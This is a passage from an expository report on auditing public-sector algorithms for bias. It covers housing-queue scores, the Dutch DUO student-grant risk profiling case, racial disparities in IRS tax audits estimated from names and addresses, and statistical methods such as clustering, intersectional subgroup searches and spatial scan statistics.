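Canvassing by neighbourhood misses high-risk tenants in generally secure areas, while targeting misses tenants in buildings that the model rates as safe. Targeting can therefore do better than canvassing and still leave most threatened tenants in a city without a visit. In St. Louis City, 7.8% of high-risk properties and 0.8% of low-risk ones had an eviction. But there were over twelve times as many low-risk properties, so these rates imply that the model had rated more than half of the properties with evictions as low-risk. In the county, the share was about 13%.

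The study did not compare the missed tenants by ethnicity. An agency could do that by taking everyone evicted in a past quarter and checking which of them each policy would have reached. It could also send some canvassers to randomly chosen low-risk buildings, where they might find tenants whose landlords force them out without going to court.

### A fairer queue with the same number of homes

The main objection to this work is that a better score does not house more people. Allegheny County was about 1,200 homes short in 2019, and no ranking would have changed that. If an audit leads to one person moving up the queue, someone else moves down. Eric Rice, who helped lead the Los Angeles redesign, told The Markup that such tools are "a function of a failed system" without enough resources.

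The order of the queue still matters to the people in it, although Rice is right about the shortage. In the Allegheny simulation, people who would have got a place only under the VI-SPDAT had an average AHA score of 4.6, compared with 9.2 for those who would have got one only under the AHA. Measuring by AHA score favours the AHA's choices, but the AHA also predicts hospital stays and jail better than the VI-SPDAT does, which suggests that much of the difference is real.

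An audit can also examine rules unrelated to the score. Allegheny removes people from the waiting list if staff cannot reach them for 45 days, unless they are in a shelter or an outreach program. This rule could affect people without a working phone most, and an auditor can check whether it removes one group more often than others. The CESTTRR researchers advise against ruling anyone ineligible for scoring below a fixed cutoff, since even an unbiased tool can give groups different average scores. They add that the most vulnerable person does not always need the most intensive kind of housing.

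Agencies can also be more honest with people who have little chance of getting a home. Under the VI-SPDAT, Allegheny County's waiting list included people whose scores were too low for them ever to be offered a place. The AHA's rules were meant to limit the list to people with a realistic chance. The county also wants to use the scores to document how many high-risk people it cannot house, a figure it could show to funders of new homes.

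## Measuring effects on groups the agency does not record: student grants and tax credits

Los Angeles and Allegheny County could compare scores by race because their records included it, but many agencies do not hold this data. Britain's welfare department has been unable to test its fraud model for racial bias, and the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers their race. A system can discriminate by a characteristic it never uses, because other data can act as a proxy for it, although some officials conclude that this is impossible. The missing data make such discrimination harder to measure.

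Auditors have found three ways to measure effects on groups the agency does not record. They can have a statistics office link the agency's records to its own and return totals for each group. They can look for clusters of people whom the system treats badly, without knowing anyone's group. Or they can estimate each person's race from their name and address. Auditors tried both linking and clustering on the same Dutch system, and comparing the results shows what clustering missed.

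### DUO's rule and the staff who applied it

The Dutch Executive Agency for Education, DUO, pays a higher student grant to people who live away from their parents. In 2024 a vocational student received €296.51 a month away from home and €90.85 at home. Some students claimed the higher rate while still living with their parents. To find them, DUO gave risk scores to more than 350,000 students between 2012 and 2023. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, give the formula:

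risk score = *R*₁ × (*R*₂ + *R*₃)

*R*₁ depends on the type of education. It is 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational training, 1.1 for the two upper levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. *R*₂ comes from a table of ages and distances, and runs from 120 for someone aged 18 or under who shares a postcode with their parents to 5 for someone aged 25 or older who lives over 50 km from them. *R*₃ adds up to 30 points for some older students, based on their registration history. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk.

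A 22-year-old who lives 3 km from their parents and has no *R*₃ points gets 65 from the table. The resulting score is 78 in the lowest vocational levels, 72 in the upper ones, 65 in higher professional education and 52 at university. Only the university student is not labelled high-risk, though the four students differ only in their type of education. If the student in the lowest vocational levels lived 30 km from their parents instead, the score would be 24.

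DUO assumed that younger students and those in "lower" types of education were less likely to have left home. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, the designers relied on their experience and "common sense", and DUO never evaluated the result.

DUO staff chose which students to visit from a list for each region, starting with the highest scores. They favoured students who lived with relatives, or with many people in a small home, and skipped student houses and people living alone. Inspectors then visited unannounced, and could question the neighbours if nobody answered. DUO only had to show it was plausible that the student did not live at the registered address. It could then reclaim about €2,000 for each year and add a fine of up to half the excess grant for a first offence.

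### From court files to official statistics

In June 2023 a group of Dutch news organisations reported on a survey of lawyers who had defended students against DUO. The organisations approached 70 lawyers, and 32 supplied information on 376 court cases. In 367 of those cases the student had a migration background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases*.

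This was good reason to investigate, but it did not measure the bias. More than half of the lawyers had not supplied figures, the others had judged their clients' backgrounds themselves, and students who go to court may differ from those DUO visits. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, said that DUO's lack of data on ethnicity made it hard to check for bias. He stopped the risk scoring and told DUO to choose students at random in the meantime.

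The consultancy PwC tried using migration statistics for each postcode, but could not determine with certainty whether DUO had treated similar cases the same way. In March 2024 Dijkgraaf apologised for indirect discrimination, which means disadvantaging a protected group through a rule that looks neutral, without adequate justification. NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) reports that he pointed to features such as how far students live from their parents, because students with a migration background usually live closer.

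Better figures came two months later from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which knows where residents and their parents were born. The check had three steps:

1. DUO sent the office its student records, with citizen service numbers, the rule's inputs and what happened to each student.
2. The office matched these records to countries of birth.
3. It returned totals for 1,401 groups, such as students in one risk category. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for the smallest groups.

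DUO and its auditor, the foundation Algorithm Audit, therefore never saw an individual student's origin. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) counts students as having a non-European migration background if they or a parent were born outside Europe. These students made up 22% of the 248,650 people who received the grant in February 2014. The table compares them with students of Dutch origin.

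| What happened to the student | How many times as likely with a non-European background |
|---|---|
| The rule labelled them high risk | 2.0 |
| Staff picked them for a visit | 6.2 |
| Staff picked them, among students labelled high risk | 5.5 |
| Staff picked them, among students labelled low risk | 1.8 |
| They had a visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |

If staff had picked the same share of each group within the high-risk and low-risk classes, the final gap could not have exceeded 2.0. Most of the disparity therefore arose after the rule had assigned the scores, and an audit of the score alone would have missed it. The rule may still have caused some of the extra gap, because staff began with the highest scores within each class. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It suggested that instructions such as skipping student houses could have widened the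 gap, but did not test which ones did.

In the last row, students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be picked, but only 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found no misuse. If every selected student had a visit, visits to this group were about half as likely to find no misuse as visits to students of Dutch origin. Misuse may have been more common among the students staff picked from this group, or DUO may have accepted weaker evidence against them. DUO lost about one in four of the court cases, so its findings are not a reliable measure of actual misuse.

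DUO had made some random checks in 2014 and 2017, but too few to show whether true misuse differed between the groups. If the real rates were 5% and 10%, an auditor would need about 430 students from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because DUO cannot see students' origin, it could not select 430 from the smaller group. That group made up 22% of the total, so DUO would have to check about 2,000 students at random and have the results linked to data on origin afterwards. In 2023 DUO was planning 4,000 home visits a year, so it could have answered the question within a year by choosing students at random.

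The linked figures also broadly confirmed the lawyers' account. In each of the four years examined, 79–85% of the students who filed an objection with DUO had a non-European background. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, so the disparity came from which students it accused. Dijkgraaf described the bias as "even more pronounced than we thought" (*Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, Erasmus Magazine).

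In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory check was invalid. The next month the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, according to Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reports that the Dutch data protection authority also found that the education agency, DUO, had broken privacy law because it had no objective justification for its risk factors.

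The government is reversing every financial penalty that resulted from these checks between 2012, when the scoring began, and June 2023. DUO made the first repayments in September 2025, according to the Dutch Ministry of Education. A parliamentary motion, Boomsma (2026), *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, describes a plan to pay €2,000 in damages to students who had been fined. The ministry hoped to start handling damages after the summer of 2026 and finish in 2030.

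### Looking for clusters without group data

Holstege and colleagues then returned to the 2014 data to see whether a tool that knew nothing about origin would have found the same problem. They used bias-aware clustering, which looks for groups of similar people whom a system treats differently from everyone else. The auditor first chooses a measure of treatment. Here it was 1 if the rule labelled a student high risk and 0 if it did not. The algorithm then works as follows:

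1. Put everyone in one cluster.
2. Among the clusters it has not yet tried to split, choose the one in which the measure varies most.
3. Split it in two, putting together students who share the most characteristics.
4. Keep the split if both halves are large enough.
5. Repeat until no cluster can be split further.

The published version also requires at least one half to have an average at least as high as the original cluster's. This is always true because the original average lies between the averages of the two halves, so only the minimum size limits the splitting.

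A search for differences will turn up some by chance. To guard against this, Holstege and colleagues used sample splitting, building the clusters from 80% of the students and comparing flag rates in the other 20%. If a cluster looked unusual only by chance, the difference should disappear in that second group.

Testing several clusters raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of one, three independent tests have a 14% chance of at least one, and five have a 23% chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with three clusters the threshold for each falls from 5% to 1.7%. In simulations with no real differences between clusters, the two safeguards together kept false alarms at or below 5%. However, the correction also makes real differences harder to detect.

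The tool found three clusters among 214,599 students:

| Cluster | Students | Labelled high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, typically living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mainly vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The ranking by flag rate matches the ranking by origin, but this was an easy test of the tool. DUO's rule calculated the score almost entirely from education, age and distance from parents, and the tool clustered students by the same three features. Students in the same cluster therefore had similar scores, and flag rates were bound to differ between clusters. Sample splitting and the Bonferroni correction protect against chance findings, but chance was never a likely explanation here. Anyone with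 the score table could have seen that DUO flagged vocational students living near their parents more often than university students living far away.

The simulations by Holstege and colleagues show the same weakness. Even when the true outcome was equally common in every cluster, a model's predictions differed between clusters, and an ordinary test often gave a false positive. They propose a permutation test, in which the auditor shuffles the true outcomes among people many times to see how large a difference appears when the features carry no information. This requires knowing the true outcomes, and DUO had reviewed only 3,179 students.

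The researchers, not the tool, linked the clusters to students' origin. Statistics Netherlands supplied the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance, and the researchers averaged those shares within each cluster. Without those figures, an auditor would have known that the rule flagged many vocational students but would have had to guess their origin.

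Each cluster also mixes students of different backgrounds, which can hide differences between groups. The figures in the table imply that only about 35% of students with a non-European background were in the most-flagged cluster. About half were in the middle one, where the flag rate was close to average. If the rule had treated everyone within a cluster alike, students with a non-European background would have been about 1.5 times as likely as others to get the high-risk label. The linked records show a ratio of 2.0, though this compares them with students of Dutch origin. The tool also examined only the score, so it could not detect the larger gap that arose when staff chose whom to visit.

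Clustering should be more useful for a system too complex to read as a table, such as Rotterdam's welfare model with its 315 inputs. It would also be more informative if it used a measure that the system does not calculate from the same features, such as visits that found nothing. Holstege and colleagues present clustering as a starting point for human judgment and say it cannot establish unlawful discrimination by itself.

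### Estimating race from names and addresses

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used records of about 148 million American tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The records did not include race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They used mortgage applications to find how common each first name was among Black people and others, and census data to do the same for surnames and for neighbourhoods of 600 to 3,000 people.

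The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which updates a starting probability with each new piece of evidence. It is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the probability that someone is Black divided by the probability that they are not:

odds after = odds before × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio is how common the name or neighbourhood is among Black people divided by how common it is among everyone else. Suppose 12% of the population is Black, so the starting odds are 12 to 88, or 0.136. If someone's first name is twice as common among Black people as among everyone else, their surname three times and their neighbourhood four times, the odds become 0.136 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 3.27, which is a 77% probability that the person is Black.

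Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among people of the same race, first names, surnames and neighbourhoods are unrelated. This is probably untrue, because relatives often live near each other. But Elzayn and colleagues got similar results when they used neighbourhoods alone, which avoids the assumption.

The researchers used two methods to turn estimated probabilities of race into an audit rate for each group. To compare them, suppose the IRS audits 26 of 1,000 taxpayers who each have an 80% probability of being Black, and 14 of another 1,000 who each have a 20% probability.

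The **weighted average** counts each person partly in both groups. The estimated audit rate for Black taxpayers is (26 × 0.8 + 14 × 0.2) ÷ 1,000, or 2.36%. For everyone else it is (26 × 0.2 + 14 × 0.8) ÷ 1,000, or 1.64%. The gap is 0.72 percentage points.

The audit rate rises from 1.4% in the set where people have a 20% probability of being Black to 2.6% in the set where they have an 80% probability. Extending a straight line through these two points gives a rate of 1% for someone who is certainly not Black and 3% for someone who certainly is, a gap of 2 percentage points.

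The weighted average is right if the IRS audits people with the same probability at the same rate, whatever their race. The straight line is right if audit rates differ by race but not by name and neighbourhood among people of the same race. Both situations would produce exactly the same 26 and 14 audits, so these data alone cannot show which is true. In general, if *D* is the true gap,

weighted-average gap = *D* − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] ÷ Var(*B*)

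straight-line gap = *D* + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] ÷ Var(*b*)

Here *Y* is whether the IRS audited a taxpayer, *B* is whether they are Black and *b* is the estimated probability that they are Black. The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same *b*. The second is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, it audits those with a higher *b* more often. When both are positive, the weighted average understates the gap and the straight line overstates it, so the true gap lies between the two estimates.

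To check this, the researchers matched about 2.5 million North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, to tax returns. The estimated probabilities were reasonably accurate, and both covariances were positive. Voters may not represent all taxpayers, but the pattern was similar after the researchers reweighted the sample to match the US population, and in six other states with smaller matched samples.

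The weighted average gave an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, which is 2.9 times as high. The straight line gave a ratio of 4.7, so the disparity is large by either estimate. Results were similar in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

The bounds are less reliable for smaller groups. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that depends largely on income and the number of children. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants, and both conditions held for EITC claimants as a group. Among people who did not claim the credit, the researchers could not confirm the second condition, and the true gap in North Carolina slightly exceeded the upper bound.

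### Why predicting wrongly claimed credits widened the gap

The IRS audits people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) more often than other taxpayers, whatever their race, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it. In the study's main calculation, this explained only about a fifth of the overall gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers, while around 70% came from the difference in audit rates between Black and other claimants. The audits affected claimants' finances because about two-thirds took place before the IRS paid the refund, and claimants who did not reply usually lost the credit.

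Larger errors by Black taxpayers did not explain the gap either. Researchers cannot test this with ordinary audits because of the selective labels problem, but the IRS also audits a random sample of returns. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these random audits to compare claimants who had underreported their taxes by similar amounts. Black claimants had a higher audit rate at every level of underreporting.

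The IRS used an automated program to choose about three-quarters of the EITC returns it audited. The program was designed to find wrongly claimed credits rather than unpaid tax from any source. To see what difference this focus made, the researchers treated the randomly audited claimants as the whole population, ranked them in four ways and simulated auditing the top 1.45% of each ranking. Two rankings used the actual audit results, which no agency could know in advance, and two used predictions from a machine-learning model.

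| How the returns are ranked | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreporting per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Actual total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

By the weighted average, the IRS actually audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others. Selecting audits by predicted wrongly claimed credits gave a similar result. Selecting them by predicted total unpaid tax reversed the gap and found more money per audit.

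The two targets find different kinds of mistake. Many of the taxpayers selected by the credit rankings had claimed a child who did not qualify, an error made by about 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others. This may be partly because fewer Black parents are married, and the rules usually stop people claiming an unmarried partner's child, even one they help support. The largest sums of unpaid tax came from people, disproportionately not Black, who had hidden so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit. Ranking by total unpaid tax puts these people at the top because hidden income, unlike the credit, has no maximum.

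The choice of target explains only part of the gap, and prediction errors seem to have added to it. A perfect ranking by wrongly claimed credits would have produced a gap of about 1.1 points, but the model's predictions produced one of about 1.8, and the real gap was almost 2.0. One likely source of these errors is the birth records the IRS uses to check whether a child qualifies, which more often lack the father's details when the taxpayer is Black.

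Changing the target would make audits much more expensive. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93% of those audited, so total costs would rise almost tenfold if the number of audits stayed the same. The researchers estimate that the extra unpaid tax found would more than cover this, but the IRS would need more trained auditors or would have to do fewer audits at first.

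The new ranking could also be criticised as unfair, because under it the IRS would audit non-Black claimants nearly four times as often as Black claimants. That gap would be easier to defend if it reflected who owed the most, but the model exaggerated it, as it did the gap in wrongly claimed credits. The IRS would therefore need to test the new system too. Congress does not require the agency to put wrongly claimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax, so the IRS is largely free to choose which to target.

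Elzayn and colleagues report that in 2023 the IRS said it would study whether it could check more business deductions by post, which would make those audits cheaper. This response is limited, because it would not by itself change what the selection program predicts. The latest tax year in their data is 2018, so the data cannot show whether the gap had narrowed by 2026. The IRS could find out by repeating the analysis on newer returns.

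### Choosing a method within European privacy law

| | Linked official statistics | Clustering | Names and addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Identifiers that a statistics office can match to origin | The system's inputs and results | Names, addresses, population tables and a sample with known race |
| Main errors | Broad categories; missing figures for very small groups | Finds differences built into the rule; cannot say which protected group they affect | Wrong probabilities; bounds that may fail for some groups |
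| Privacy | The statistics office sees individual origins, but the agency and auditor get only totals | Nobody needs data on origin | Creates an estimate of race for each person |

Linking is the best choice where a trustworthy statistics office holds the data. It gave the clearest results in the DUO case and let auditors follow students through each stage. But auditors can only use the office's categories. Statistics Netherlands counts someone as Dutch if both parents were born in the Netherlands, so the audit could not detect discrimination against the grandchildren of immigrants.

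Estimating from names is the better option in a country with no such records, if names and neighbourhoods differ enough between groups. It may work badly for groups without distinctive names. The American study compared only Black and non-Black taxpayers, and counted Hispanic and multiracial people as non-Black, so we can learn little from it about other minorities.

In Europe, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of sensitive data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. It generally doesn't cover age and gender, so an agency has less excuse for failing to test for bias by age or gender. The EU's AI Act adds a possible exception where using sensitive data is "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. Holstege and colleagues (2025) say it is unclear how the two laws fit together. Amnesty International adds that a simple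 rule like DUO's may not count as an "AI system" under the Act, in which case the exception might not help people auditing it.

An estimate of how likely a named person is to be of a particular race is arguably sensitive data too. A European agency that wanted to use the American method should therefore get legal advice first and keep the estimates from anyone who decides individual cases. In the US study, Treasury economists handled the steps that required names and gave the other researchers anonymous results. They matched voter records in a separate, restricted environment and left out information on voting and party membership.

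Clustering raises the fewest privacy problems because it does not use ethnicity, but for the same reason it cannot show whether ethnic groups are affected differently. An agency that finds a suspicious cluster should then request linked totals for the people affected. This need not take long. In the DUO case, Statistics Netherlands delivered its figures in May 2024, less than a year after the journalists' reports. DUO had used the rule for 11 years without asking for them.

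## Searching a map for clusters that nobody named in advance

Auditors who compare groups can only find harm to the groups on their list. If the harm falls on a combination of groups, or on a few streets either side of a district boundary, every group and district on the list can look normal. Auditors who don't know where the harm is have to search for it, and searching thousands of groups or places produces far more chance findings than testing a few. Holstege and colleagues had to guard against chance findings when they tested just three clusters of Dutch students.

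### Fair by sex, fair by ethnicity, unfair to a combination

Suppose a system selects benefit claims for investigation, and each of four groups includes 1,000 innocent people. The table shows how many people in each group it wrongly flags.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 20 (2%) | 180 (18%) | 10% |
| Ethnic minority | 180 (18%) | 20 (2%) | 10% |
| Everyone | 10% | 10% | 10% |

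If a system wrongly flags minority men and majority women nine times as often as everyone else, audits by sex and by ethnicity can each still find equal rates. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party, though the problem can arise without intent. In the paper's experiments, standard machine-learning methods produced similar gaps on real data.

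Testing every combination of characteristics can produce hundreds of false alarms, and correcting for them can hide real gaps. Suppose the records contain sex (two values), ethnicity (five), age band (six), disability (two) and district (20). An auditor can fix each characteristic at one value or ignore it, which gives 3 × 6 × 7 × 3 × 21 = 7,938 groups, including the whole population. If the system is fair and the auditor tests the other 7,937 groups at the 5% level, about 397 of them will look unfair by chance. The Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold for each group to about 0.0006%, and the auditor would then miss many real gaps.

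The search also needs a limit on what counts as a group. Otherwise, the people a system makes mistakes about would count as a group, and any system that makes mistakes would be unfair to them. Kearns and colleagues therefore search only among groups that a simple rule can describe, such as women under 25 in one district. They proved that this search is equivalent to a machine-learning problem. In effect, the auditor trains a second model to predict, from protected characteristics alone, which innocent people the system flags. If the second model does better than guesswork on new cases, the auditor has found a group that the system treats differently.

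No fast method is guaranteed to find every harmed group, but ordinary techniques such as logistic regression often work. Kearns and colleagues tried their method on Communities and Crime, a research benchmark dataset, using 18 protected attributes.

Their measure multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. A gap of 30 percentage points for 1% of people counts the same as a gap of one point for 30%. The weighting stops tiny groups from dominating the results, but it also makes severe harm to a small group look minor, as an overall average does. An auditor looking for clustered harm should also report the largest unweighted gaps, with their margins of error.

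Zhang and Neill search more widely in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016), looking for the subgroup whose real outcomes differ most from a model's predictions. Just 20 districts can be combined in about a million ways, but their method sorts the districts so that it checks only a short list. It then repeats the search on simulated data to see how large a difference chance can produce. Kearns and colleagues objected that searching all possible subgroups risks fitting noise. The simulations guard against false alarms, but the wider the search, the larger a real gap has to be for the method to detect it.

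The auditor also has to decide what kind of bias to look for. Conditional Bias Scan, the method in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023), can search for risk scores that are too high, which matter most in fraud checks, or too low, which matter most when an agency uses scores to decide who gets help. It can compare the scores of people who had the same outcome, or the outcomes of people who had the same score.

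### How a scan statistic works

The scan statistic applies the same idea to a map. Martin Kulldorff published the best-known version in 1997, and health researchers have used it to find clusters of disease. For an audit of wrongful flags, it works like this:

1. Draw candidate circles. Centre them on many points across the map and enlarge each one in steps, usually stopping when it contains half the population.
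2. Score each circle by comparing two explanations of the data. One is that the same rate of wrongful flags applies everywhere, and the other is that the rate inside the circle differs from the rate outside.
3. Keep the highest score on the map.
4. Make simulated maps. Leave every decision where it is, but assign the wrongful flags at random, using the overall rate. Search each simulated map in the same way and keep its highest score.
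5. Rank the real map's highest score among the simulated ones. If it comes *k*th out of *w* maps, counting the real one, the p-value is *k*/*w*.

Step 4 corrects for searching thousands of circles by comparing the worst circle on the real map with the worst circle on each random map, rather than with a typical one.

The score in step 2 is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Let *N* be all decisions and *C* all wrongful flags, and let *n* and *c* be the numbers inside the circle. With *p* = *C*/*N* as the overall rate, *a* = *c*/*n* as the rate inside and *b* = (*C* − *c*)/(*N* − *n*) as the rate outside,

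two-rate fit = *c* ln *a* + (*n* − *c*) ln(1 − *a*) + (*C* − *c*) ln *b* + (*N* − *n* − *C* + *c*) ln(1 − *b*)

one-rate fit = *C* ln *p* + (*N* − *C*) ln(1 − *p*)

score = two-rate fit − one-rate fit

Suppose a city has made 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 were wrongful flags, and one circle on the map contains 400 of those decisions, including 72 wrongful flags. The wrongful flag rate is 18% inside the circle and 9.67% outside it (928 of 9,600). The log-likelihood is −3,238.4 with separate rates for inside and outside, and −3,250.8 with a single rate for the whole city. The score is the difference, 12.4, which means the data are about 240,000 times as likely with two rates as with one.

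That ratio exaggerates the evidence, because the auditor chose the circle for its high score. If someone had named this zone in advance, the chance of 72 or more wrongful flags when 40 were expected would be less than one in a million. In a search of 2,000 circles, the chance that at least one would score this high is still only about one in a thousand. The auditor would confirm this by simulation. If none of 999 simulated maps had a circle scoring 12.4 or more, the p-value would be 1/1,000.

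Small clusters are much harder to find. A zone of 100 decisions with the same 18% rate scores only 3.0, and a search of thousands of circles on random data will nearly always find a higher score. But if a residents' group had complained about that zone before anyone searched the records, the auditor could have tested it alone, and the probability of 18 or more wrongful flags occurring by chance would have been only about 1%. A specific complaint can therefore reveal a small cluster that a scan would miss, as long as the complaint was not based on the same data.

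### Mortgages in America and crimes in Los Angeles

*Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applies the scan statistic to algorithmic decisions. It defines a system as spatially fair if the rate of good outcomes is the same inside and outside every region. One sentence in the paper reverses the rule for interpreting the p-value. The correct rule is that a p-value below the chosen threshold is evidence against fairness.

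Their main test used 206,418 mortgage applications that Bank of America approved or refused in 2021, of which it approved 62%. They divided the country into a grid of 100 by 50 cells and found 59 cells with significantly unusual approval rates. A score above 9.6 was significant at the 0.5% level, and the highest-scoring cell, in northern California, scored about 1,000. The bank had approved 84% of the almost 8,000 applications there. Because the test detects both unusually high and unusually low approval rates, an auditor concerned with harm has to separate the two.

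Sacharidis and colleagues then scanned 2,000 overlapping squares of different sizes and found that 700 were significant. They present these regions as places where an auditor should check whether the difference is justified. The scan doesn't establish that the bank discriminated there, because it used only location and outcome, not applicants' incomes or debts, and approval rates would vary across the United States even if the bank treated everyone alike. With over 200,000 records, the test can also detect quite small variations.

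They also trained their own model, which the police were not using, to recognise serious crimes in Los Angeles police records. It correctly identified 58% of serious crimes across the city, but only 51% of the almost 3,000 in one area of Hollywood. A scan can therefore search for differences in accuracy as well as in decisions.

### From where people live to where they spend their days

These scans assign each person to one place, usually their home. But people also work, shop and worship elsewhere, and a model that uses data on their movements may treat them differently because of where they go. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) extends the scan to include these other places. In its example, a lender approves 60% of applicants overall, but only 40% of those who regularly visit a certain place of worship,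 a discount supermarket and a particular residential block.

The method finds the places where each person stayed for at least ten minutes, lays a grid over the map and keeps the eight cells where that person stopped on the most days. It forms a group from everyone who shares a cell or a combination of cells, which need not be next to each other. It scores each group as the ordinary scan scores a circle, and shuffles the outcomes among people to see what scores chance would produce. It repeats the process with 40 grids, with cells from 50 metres to a kilometre wide.

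Lettich and colleagues found no suitable real dataset, so they simulated 100,000 people moving around Atlanta for ten days. They lowered or raised the rate of favourable decisions for about 400 people who shared a pattern, and counted how often the search detected the change. The last two columns cover only the tests in which it succeeded.

| Gap in outcomes | Tests in which the search found a pattern | Affected people it identified | Identified people who were really affected |
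|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 45% | 67% | 60% |
| 30 points | 94% | 82% | 35% |
| 40 points | 99.8% | 93% | 19% |

The search missed a 20-point gap, the size in the lending example, more than half the time. Larger gaps were easy to detect but harder to identify precisely, because many combinations that only partly overlapped the true pattern also became significant. With a 40-point gap, four out of five people the search listed as victims were not victims. The researchers suggest using coarse grids to find the general area, then finer ones to narrow it down.

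Every test dataset contained an unfair pattern, so these results do not show how often the method raises false alarms. An agency would also need days of movement records for everyone in the audit. Collecting such records just for an audit would be hard to justify, so the method mainly suits models that already use them.

### Redrawing the boundaries

Results for areas depend on where the boundaries are drawn. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem, or the zoning problem. Suppose four blocks in a row each have 100 innocent households, and a system wrongly flags 4, 20, 20 and 4 households in them, respectively.

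| Districts | Rates of wrongful flags |
|---|---|
| Blocks 1–2 and blocks 3–4 | 12% and 12% |
| Blocks 1–3 and block 4 | 14.7% and 4% |
| Block 1, blocks 2–3 and block 4 | 4%, 20% and 4% |

The households and flags are the same each time, but the gap between the best and worst districts is zero, 10.7 points or 16 points. Similarly, reporters found ethnic disparities in PredPol's crime predictions within areas that had looked uniform as a whole.

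In *Fairness by “Where”*, Xie, He and colleagues (2022) show that the way an auditor divides a map can completely hide a model's unfairness. In their example, the model is always right in the western half of the map and always wrong in the eastern half. If an auditor cuts the map into horizontal strips, the model is 50% accurate in each strip and looks perfectly fair. They propose measuring how much accuracy varies under many different grids and looking at the whole range of results.

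They tested this on a model that identified crops in satellite images of California's Central Valley. They retrained it to be fair on one grid of four cells, then measured how uneven its accuracy was across 24 grids. By one measure, retraining on the single grid reduced the unevenness by only 2%, while retraining with all 24 reduced it by 21%. By the other measure, the reductions were 31% and 39%. A developer who improves fairness on one official map may therefore achieve little on another.

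Averaging over many grids is not reliable when people are spread unevenly. Sacharidis and colleagues made a fair map by giving random outcomes to places in Florida where people had applied for mortgages, and an unfair one where people in the western half got twice as many good outcomes. The average variation was higher on the fair map (0.0522, compared with 0.0431) because many of its cells contained only a few people, who by chance all had good outcomes or all had bad ones. The scan statistic classified both maps correctly because it accounts for the number of people.

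An operator who has seen the results could choose boundaries that hide a cluster. *Sailing in the Location-Based Fairness-Bias Sphere* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that developers could also steer a model towards a wide range of fairness results on different maps without making it less accurate. The best protection is for someone other than the operator to set the boundaries before seeing any outcomes, preferably using areas that another body drew for another purpose. The auditor should then repeat the test with larger, smaller and shifted areas and publish every result. Overlapping circles are harder to manipulate, but boundaries can still affect the results. Sacharidis and colleagues knew only each applicant's census tract, so they placed all the applicants from a tract at its centre, and the scan therefore still depended on how the tracts were drawn.

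### Deciding in advance what a fair map looks like

A scan tests whether outcomes are the same everywhere, which is seldom true even of a fair system. However, Saxena, Horn and colleagues warn in *Position* (2026) against treating location as a neutral variable, because it correlates with race and national origin. An auditor therefore needs to allow for some differences between places without explaining away discrimination. Jafta and colleagues proposed a six-step protocol for this in 2026.

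To define who is comparable, the regulator works with experts and affected people to list the features that may legitimately influence the decision, such as income for a loan. The auditor then removes the part of each feature that location explains. If applicants earn £25,000 on average in one area and £40,000 in another, someone earning £30,000 in the first is comparable to someone earning £45,000 in the second. Many lenders would dispute that comparison, and the protocol requires them to do so at this stage, before anyone knows how it affects the result.

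The regulator declares how finely a fair system's outcomes may legitimately vary across the map. The protocol represents this variation as a smooth surface made from a grid of overlapping bumps. A 2 × 2 grid allows only broad trends across the whole city, while grids with more bumps allow differences between smaller areas.

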